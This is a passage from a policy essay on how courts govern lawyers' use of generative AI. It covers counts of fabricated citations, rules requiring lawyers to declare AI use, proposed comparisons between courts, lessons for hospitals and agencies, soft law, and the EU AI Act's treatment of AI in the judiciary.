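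The table also includes only courts that acted. Zheng, a former litigator who tracks AI policies, found that 167 of 249 Canadian courts and tribunals had no AI policy by July 2026, so the median Canadian lag was already over 43 months and still growing. Large courts can also be slow. The Federal Court of Australia released its practice note on generative AI more than 40 months after ChatGPT's release, according to barnoldlaw's *GenAI* (2026).

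### Counting fabricated citations

Guidance issued quickly is of little use if nobody changes their behaviour. For generative AI, the most obvious measure of change is how many invented cases still reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the subject. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

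The total rose from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 by 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But a running total can only go up, so it is poor evidence for the claim in *Commit or Abstain?* that the cases "keep growing".

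The quarterly figures fell during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376, or about four a day, in the third. In the first 54 days of the fourth quarter he logged 117, about two a day. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that, all things considered, he does not think there are that many cases.

Part of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but on 16 December 2025 the database held only 690. Even at five new decisions a day, the rest of that December would add only about 75, so he must have found roughly 180 older cases later, which increased his count by nearly a quarter. A correction of that size would lift the third quarter of 2026 back to about the level of the first. The fourth-quarter drop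 looks too large for late discoveries to explain completely, though the newest weeks are also the least complete.

National counts come from different trackers with different definitions.

| Country | Count | Date | What the tracker includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 | 10 October 2026 | Cases in Charlotin's database |
| Canada | 186 | Early July 2026 | Decisions that flagged fictitious citations |
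| United Kingdom | 100 | 28 October 2026 | Confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents |

The American figure, 68% of the 2,184 cases then listed, comes from Vaquill, a legal software company that downloaded the database. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get in the US. Canada has about an eighth of the US population and, on Zheng's count, about an eighth as many cases, so American lawyers and litigants may not be unusually careless. Zheng's earlier count, in March, was 111.

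Most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's own collection, provisionally attributes 64% of its entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms, and classes 18% as mixed or unclear. The Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, accounts for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%.

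Lee warns that these shares describe the collection and not how often each group gets things wrong, so they do not show that litigants in person make more mistakes than lawyers. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many AI-written documents each group files. Judges may also be more likely to check the citations of someone without legal training.

### Why the count proves little by itself

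The count depends on how many people use AI, how often it invents cases, and how often a court notices and writes about it. If the number of AI-written filings tripled while the share containing an invented case halved, the number of filings with invented cases would still rise by 50%, even though filers had become more careful or had better software.

AI use has certainly grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases. The size of the rise is less certain. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints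 depending on its settings, and the Stanford researchers calibrated their estimate against filings known to contain invented citations.

More people are also suing without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% afterwards. They brought an average of 6,423 cases a quarter, up from 4,152. Their complaints that showed signs of AI drafting contained more citations, and each extra one could refer to a case that does not exist. The study cannot prove that AI caused the increase in lawsuits without a lawyer, because it did not observe who used AI.

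The software's error rate has not fallen steadily either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions invented or mismatched about 25% of them. The best version, from August 2024, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. Newer versions also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. Charlotin could still be right that better models explain the fall in 2026, since the experiment stopped at the end of 2025.

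Detection of cases involving fake citations is uneven. A law librarian at the University of North Carolina found them through an automatic alert on the legal database Westlaw, but the alert stopped working when Westlaw reworded the warning it attaches to decisions that mention fake citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Search methods also produce very different totals. For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu and Hutson searched an official collection of US federal opinions in April 2026 for the words "artificial intelligence" near the start. They found about 127 in which the dispute concerned AI used in legal proceedings, when Charlotin's database held well over a thousand cases worldwide.

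eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because people looking harder should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database can include an invented case only if a judge noticed it and wrote about it. A judge who trusted a fake citation in 2023 left no decision for anyone to find later.

A falling count can mislead in the same way. Once invented citations become routine, a busy judge may take one line to reject a filing that contains them, or let the lawyer replace it, and no tracker will record the incident.

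### Declarations that almost nobody makes

Canada's Federal Court provides the best evidence on whether people obey a rule about declaring AI use. Paul Crampton, its chief justice at the time, said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared it, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. If 1% of those filings contained AI-written text, about 280 should have declared it, and at most about one in 70 of them did. If 10% contained it, at most about one in 700 complied.

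Nobody knows the true share. Crampton said that people might not be using AI in their filings, might not know about the rule, or might be ignoring it. It is hard to believe that all but a handful of documents were prepared without AI. Crampton told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that when conference speakers ask who uses AI, more than half the room raises a hand. Still, some of those lawyers will use it only for emails or research, and the rule exempts AI that only suggests edits.

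Fear of making a bad impression doesn't fully explain the low compliance either. In May 2024 the Federal Court promised not to draw negative conclusions from a declaration, yet compliance remained "almost non-existent", according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. Zheng recommends the same combination of a duty to disclose AI use and a promise not to hold it against anyone. The promise is fair, but the court's experience suggests it doesn't produce many declarations.

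Weak enforcement is a more likely reason. In June 2025 the court for the first time ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally for failing to declare AI use, and set the amount at $100. The court discovered the failure only because two of his citations were fake. A lawyer who used AI, checked the citations and said nothing had almost no chance of getting caught. Crampton told Schmitz that the court would raise the penalties if it had to, but a bigger penalty does little to deter breaches the court is unlikely to detect.

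When every filer must sign a certificate, a court can easily measure compliance but learns much less about whether behaviour changed. In Judge Brantley Starr's Texas cases, for example, every filer could promise to have checked the citations without the court knowing whether anybody had looked up a single case.

### A comparison that could tell

To find out whether a rule works, researchers would have to count invented citations themselves instead of relying on judges to report them. They could check every citation in a random sample of filings from a court that adopted a rule and from a similar court that did not, covering the year before the rule and the year after it.

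Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 filings contain an invented case in each of two courts, and one court then adopts a rule. A year later the figure is 15 in the court with the rule and 30 in the other. The rule may have prevented about 15 bad filings per 1,000, because without it the first court's figure would probably have risen as much as the second's. But since fabricated citations increased in both courts, a newspaper could reasonably report that the rule had failed.

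There does not seem to be a published study of this kind, although software has made one affordable. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from old briefs and asked AI systems to find them. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors. Judging by its overall score, only about four in ten of the citations it flagged were wrong, so a person would have to review each one. It reliably spotted cases that do not exist, which matters most here, but was much worse at spotting wrong page numbers. Researchers would still need several thousand filings from each court, because invented cases are rare.

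Choosing which courts to compare would be harder than checking the citations. A court may adopt or tighten a rule because it has a serious problem, as the Eastern District of Texas did, and its rule would then look useless when the court is compared with one that never needed a rule. Lawyers also work in more than one court, so if a warning from one judge makes them more careful everywhere, the comparison will understate the rule's effect.

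American standing orders avoid part of this difficulty. Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so the lawyers who appeared before Starr had not chosen him. Researchers could compare filings in his cases with filings before his Dallas colleagues who had no AI order, from May 2023 until the district-wide rule took effect in September 2024. One judge has too few cases for a reliable comparison, but enough judges issued orders that researchers could pool the results. Some of them, like Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago, later withdrew their orders, so researchers could also check whether filings got worse afterwards.

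Comparing courts that had AI rules with courts that did not yet have them would give stronger evidence than Cohen-Sasson's before-and-after comparison, though it could use the same methods. ChatGPT reached every federal court on the same day, which left no unaffected group to compare, but court rules on AI began on many different dates.

### Variation between courts

Those differing dates and texts burden everyone who files documents. In the United States alone, Ropes & Gray's tracker lists 674 orders and notices. In Canada, Zheng found that 82 of the 249 courts and tribunals had rules or guidance, of which 19 require disclosure of AI use and six ban some uses. Canadian Lawyer counted only 21 courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants, which suggests that much of the variety comes from tribunals.

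The Canadian requirements differ in ways that a lawyer could easily miss.

| Body | What a person who files a document must do |
|---|---|
| Federal Court | Declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph |
| Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board | State in one sentence that they used AI |
| Alberta Utilities Commission | Identify the paragraphs and explain how they used AI |
| British Columbia's Provincial Court | Disclose AI use if the judge asks |
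| Ontario Land Tribunal | Disclose AI use and confirm that they reviewed every authority |
| British Columbia's Health Professions Review Board | Never put any part of the record into an AI tool |

A firm that works in several provinces could write an internal checklist, at some expense. Someone representing themselves usually has one case before one tribunal, so finding the rule matters more to them than differences between courts. Zheng praises the federal Social Security Tribunal for telling people in plain language to search for a case in legal databases and warning that a case they cannot find may not exist. That advice would be as useful in any other tribunal.

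The advisory body for New York's commercial courts proposed an AI rule for lawyers in those courts only. The court system's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended rejecting it, mainly because the committee wanted any such rule to apply in every court in the state. A statewide rule is simpler for lawyers, but a rule for the commercial courts alone would have allowed a comparison with the state's other courts.

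Supporters of local variation say it lets courts experiment, but courts have done little real experimenting so far because nobody collected results. Barker found no federal district with a full archive of its expired standing orders, so a researcher might struggle to learn which judges had an AI order in a given month of 2023.

Courts could get most of the benefits of both approaches by agreeing on one text and introducing it in stages. If half of a state's counties, chosen at random, adopted it in January and the rest in July, filers would face different rules for only six months. The later counties would serve as the comparison group during that time, provided someone had arranged beforehand to sample the filings.

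## What the record suggests for other institutions that use AI

Hospitals, government agencies and AI companies also have to decide how their own staff may use AI, and many start where judges did, with a text they write themselves. The argument for copying the courts has three premises:

1. An institution can issue guidance quickly, without waiting for a legislature.
2. It can revise that guidance as often as the technology changes.
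3. The people who write it know the work, so they are less likely than legislators to make rules that fail in practice.

The record most strongly supports the claim that internal guidance is fast, at least where one person could decide and the problem was obvious, as with live text reporting from court and remote hearings. Guidance on machine-made evidence took far longer. A hospital would probably react within days to a chatbot that invents drug doses, because a pharmacist would notice, but it could take years to react to software that makes small errors in ranking patients.

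Courts could correct their guidance quickly, which supports the second premise, but they often did not. English judges revised their AI guidance twice in 22 months, yet all three versions contained the same sentence about chatbots' weak reasoning. The best example of quick correction is New South Wales, which relaxed its rules on confidential documents within ten weeks. More often, as with remote hearings, nobody had collected the information that would show what needed changing.

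Expertise did not always help drafters anticipate how a rule would work in practice. The judges and lawyers who designed the English disclosure pilot knew litigation well but did not foresee how many hours their form would take. A hospital committee of senior doctors could likewise write a rule that suits senior doctors but overlooks how night staff use the same software. Expertise did help when drafters described a task without naming a product, as in the English direction on electronic searches.

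Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that guidance is easy to write and change. Whether people follow it depends on other conditions, which courts mostly already had and other institutions may lack.

### Four conditions behind the rules for lawyers

Court rules for lawyers relied on a named person who signs each filing, an opponent who checks it, an open record and a judge who can punish. All four were present in *Mata v. Avianca*, which is why the invented cases were discovered and the judge sanctioned the lawyers.

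Canada's Federal Court shows what happens when one of these is missing. Its rule on AI declarations had signatures, court files and a judge who could order costs. But if a brief's citations were all real, an opponent could not tell whether a chatbot had written it, and almost nobody made the declaration. Jurors who search online are similar, because nobody watches them at home. These examples differ in other ways, but they suggest that an opponent who can detect violations is the hardest of the four to do without, because a judge can punish only violations that somebody has found.

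Judges' guidance on their own use of AI lacks most of these conditions. Judges put their names to their decisions, and UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) notes that they remain personally responsible for material produced in their name. But the parties see only the finished ruling, and an appeal court can reverse it but does not fine a judge for relying on a bad AI summary. In England the judiciary also assesses its own AI tools.

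A hospital that writes AI rules for its own doctors is in much the same position as a court that writes them for its own judges. The guidance for judges is therefore its closest precedent, and it is less encouraging than the standing orders for lawyers. The errors in the New Jersey ruling came to light because a drug company could pay lawyers to read it closely.

| | Lawyers' filings | Judges' own use | Hospital | Government agency | AI developer |
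|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person who signs | Yes | Yes, for the ruling | Usually, for the patient's notes | Often only the agency's name | Depends on the company |
| Opponent who checks | Yes | Only what appears in the ruling | No | Only if someone appeals | No |
| Open record | Mostly | The ruling, but not the preparation | No, notes are confidential | Partly | What the company publishes |
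| Someone who can punish | The judge | Appeal courts can reverse a ruling | Regulators and courts, usually after harm | Courts and legislators | Regulators, in some places |

### Replacing the missing conditions

Suppose a hospital lets doctors use software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The doctor signs the notes, but few patients would notice if the software left out an allergy. A hospital has no opposing lawyer to look for mistakes, so it needs someone else to do this. It could keep the recordings for a short time, log each draft along with the doctor's changes, and have a second clinician compare a random sample of notes with the recordings.

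If one note in 100 omits something important, a reviewer who checks 300 notes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 26%. Finding rare errors therefore requires a bigger sample or reports from staff who come across them, though incident reports have the same weakness as counts of fabricated citations. Keeping recordings creates a privacy risk, so the hospital should delete them once the check is done.

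Organisations that control something the hospital wants could provide some of the missing pressure. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell scientists, who must show that they follow agreed standards before they can publish in a top journal. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a hospital that does not audit its AI notes.

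When a benefits agency uses AI to summarise claims, courts can correct some of its mistakes, because claimants can usually appeal. But many never do, and those who do may not know that the software left out their doctor's letter. The agency could name an official responsible for each system and tell claimants in the decision letter that AI summarised their file, with a list of the documents it used. This disclosure is more useful than one in a lawyer's brief, because claimants know which letters they sent and can notice if one is missing. An outside auditor should also sample decisions that nobody appealed.

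As a customer, an agency can also make a voluntary standard enforceable by copying its terms, such as a duty to keep logs, into a contract. Gutierrez's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) examines how voluntary standards can shape what public bodies buy.

AI developers' position differs most from that of the courts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes the Brazilian judicial council's AI resolution but leaves out most voluntary company commitments, because companies have no mandate to govern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the leading AI companies for defining the risks, choosing the tests and rewriting their commitments on their own. It also argued in April that no institution could force them to change or withdraw a model. That claim is now out of date for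 Europe, where enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which it keeps updated.

Outside researchers can do some of the checking that an opposing party does in court. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using information that was public by the end of 2024. All the companies are scored the same way, but the scores can't reflect a safety test that a company ran and never published, or show that a company described a test too generously. To check for either, reviewers would need access to test logs and internal incident reports. The company should not be able to choose reviewers who depend on it for their next contract. Most reviews that companies commission have this weakness.

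### What research on soft law adds

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University led what was then the largest survey of soft law on AI, which they describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period. Governments created 36% of the programmes. Only about 30% of the total publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and the researchers call the lack of enforcement the main weakness of soft law.

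The survey defines soft law as programmes that create expectations which governments cannot directly enforce. An English practice direction is not soft law under that definition, because a judge can enforce it with a costs order. Most of the 634 programmes therefore have weaker enforcement than the rules for lawyers. *Soft law 2.0*, a fuller account of the survey, shows that 79% of the programmes were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle, and only 16 programmes were certification or voluntary programmes. Some were backed by measures such as staff training, internal committees, a named champion for the subject and checks by third parties.

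The survey counted only what the programmes mentioned in public, so some organisations may have enforced their rules without saying so, and others may have described committees that never met. It also ended three years before ChatGPT's release. But the Victorian Law Reform Commission's more recent *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* reaches a similar view. It accepts that principles alone may not change behaviour, and that they need practical examples and processes behind them.

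Schmidt's case for the guidelines of CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, rests mostly on citations by national authorities and professional bodies. The better evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the Court referred to CEPEJ's guidelines when it considered whether a court's insistence on electronic filing had denied someone access to justice. In *Patricolo and Others v. Italy* (2024), it agreed with the guidelines that states should allow some flexibility when they introduce electronic filing systems.

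The guidelines have influenced how judges reason about the duties of states, but they have had less visible effect on what happens inside courts, at least for AI. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 digital and AI tools for justice systems, 51 of them added in 2025. It acknowledges that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on the tools' impact, and that there is no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. It also notes that developers often pursue technology without a clearly defined problem to solve. Schmidt argues for combining soft law with legislation.

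### Whether soft law should last

Danov (2026), in *Problems of AI Regulation*, argues that soft law on AI should be a lasting form of regulation and not a stage before legislation, because statutes lag behind the technology. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that structured self-regulation by industry may be what is available in the United States, because Congress is slow, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, and policy changes with each president. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious and expects soft law to fill the gap "at least in the short term". The Federation of American Scientists compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to build but do not last, and suggests using it to test designs for something more permanent.

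The objection to trying soft law first is that binding rules never follow. *From technology to democracy* summarises the critics' charge of "ethics washing", in which organisations adopt ethical language while resisting binding rules. Fear of legislation is one of the main incentives for adopting soft law. Game publishers, for example, created their age-rating system to keep governments out of their industry, according to *Soft law 2.0*. That system at least gave parents something they could use, but a weaker one might have kept governments out just as well.

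The courts' record suggests that guidance can displace legislation, but also that legislation is not always needed. In 1981 MPs gave up a proposed right to use tape recorders in return for a practice direction, and in 2013 ministers rejected a proposed statute on expert evidence and relied mostly on rules and a list of factors instead. But English judges accepted technology-assisted review without any statute, and nobody seems to have needed one.

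The difference probably depends largely on whether outsiders could check the results. An opponent could challenge a bad document search, ask for samples and take the dispute to a judge. But nobody counted how often judges refused tape recorders or how often unreliable experts got through, so people who had wanted a statute could never show that the soft law used instead had failed. Institutions can reasonably rely on soft law permanently if someone outside can see whether it works. If nobody can, Danov's argument about speed still justifies starting with soft law, but it doesn't justify going no further.

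### The binding backstop in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the main attempt to back courts' own rules on AI with legislation. Its high-risk category includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61 allows AI to support judges but says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

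The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* explains where it draws the line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk, or exempt |
|---|---|
| Drafting the reasoning or outcome of a judgment | Correcting the style of a judgment a judge has written |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Searching a case law database by keyword |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Sorting new claims by type |
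| Suggesting text for a decision from the results of similar cases | Transcribing a hearing, or building a chronology from the evidence |

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends more on its purpose than on the damage an error could do. The Commission accepts that a mistake in a transcript may affect someone's rights, but it does not count transcription as high-risk. A chronology that omits a crucial meeting could mislead a judge as badly as a poor draft. General chatbots are harder to classify, because nobody sells them specifically for judging. CEPEJ warns of "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of public AI tools inside courts, and a law about approved systems will do little to stop it.

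High-risk systems will have to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a court will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses one. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

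The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, the European Parliament reports. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they only give Brussels more time. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so courts will have waited more than six years for these duties to take effect, even without another postponement.

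The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were also late. The Commission expected to publish them by 2 February 2026 but released a draft on 19 May, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Courts will still depend on these guidelines to find out what the Act covers.

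The Act also limits who can check judges. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, data protection authorities or similar bodies will supervise AI in the justice system, but they may not interfere with courts' judicial work. A regulator could probably examine a drafting tool's error rate but not ask a judge why they accepted its draft. This protects judicial independence and still leaves appeal courts and other judges as the main check on how judges use the tools. Hospitals and companies have no comparable claim to independence, so a legislature can give outside reviewers much fuller access to them.

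### Five design features

The courts' mistakes and successes point to five features that an institution could build into its own AI guidance.

1. **Named responsibility.** Everyone who used AI on a document should sign for their own part. The victim's statement that an English police officer produced with Copilot shows why one signature is not enough. Somebody senior should also sign the guidance itself and answer for how it works.

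2. **A review date.** The end date on the direction for private remote hearings forced judges to decide what to keep, but they had little evidence to go on. The guidance should therefore set the date for a decision and the data to collect for it from the first day.

3. **A pilot with evaluation.** Both American experiments with cameras lacked a proper comparison. A hospital with 20 wards could introduce AI notes in ten of them, chosen at random, and compare errors before extending the system to the rest.

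4. **A published change log.** The announcement of the English judges' October 2025 guidance left out the main changes, and the New South Wales amendment history gave no reasons. A useful log would give the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. The Federal Judicial Center's unexplained removal of its climate chapter shows how much suspicion a missing reason can cause.

5. **A trigger for harder rules.** The High Court said in June 2025 that guidance on fake citations was not enough, but it took almost 17 months for an official body to recommend a practice direction. An institution could agree in advance that, for example, more than five serious errors in a random sample of 1,000 documents will lead to a binding rule or a pause.

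JUSTICE, a British legal campaign group, has proposed something close to the last of these. It wants people who use AI in the justice system to have a duty to pause, redesign or even stop a project if they identify significant risks to human rights or the rule of law, according to Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly*. The duty would be stronger with a numerical trigger, because the people running a project will seldom agree that its risks have become significant. The figure should come from random checks, since an institution that relies on reported incidents can avoid the trigger by not looking for problems. An outside body should also do the checks, or at least be able to repeat them.
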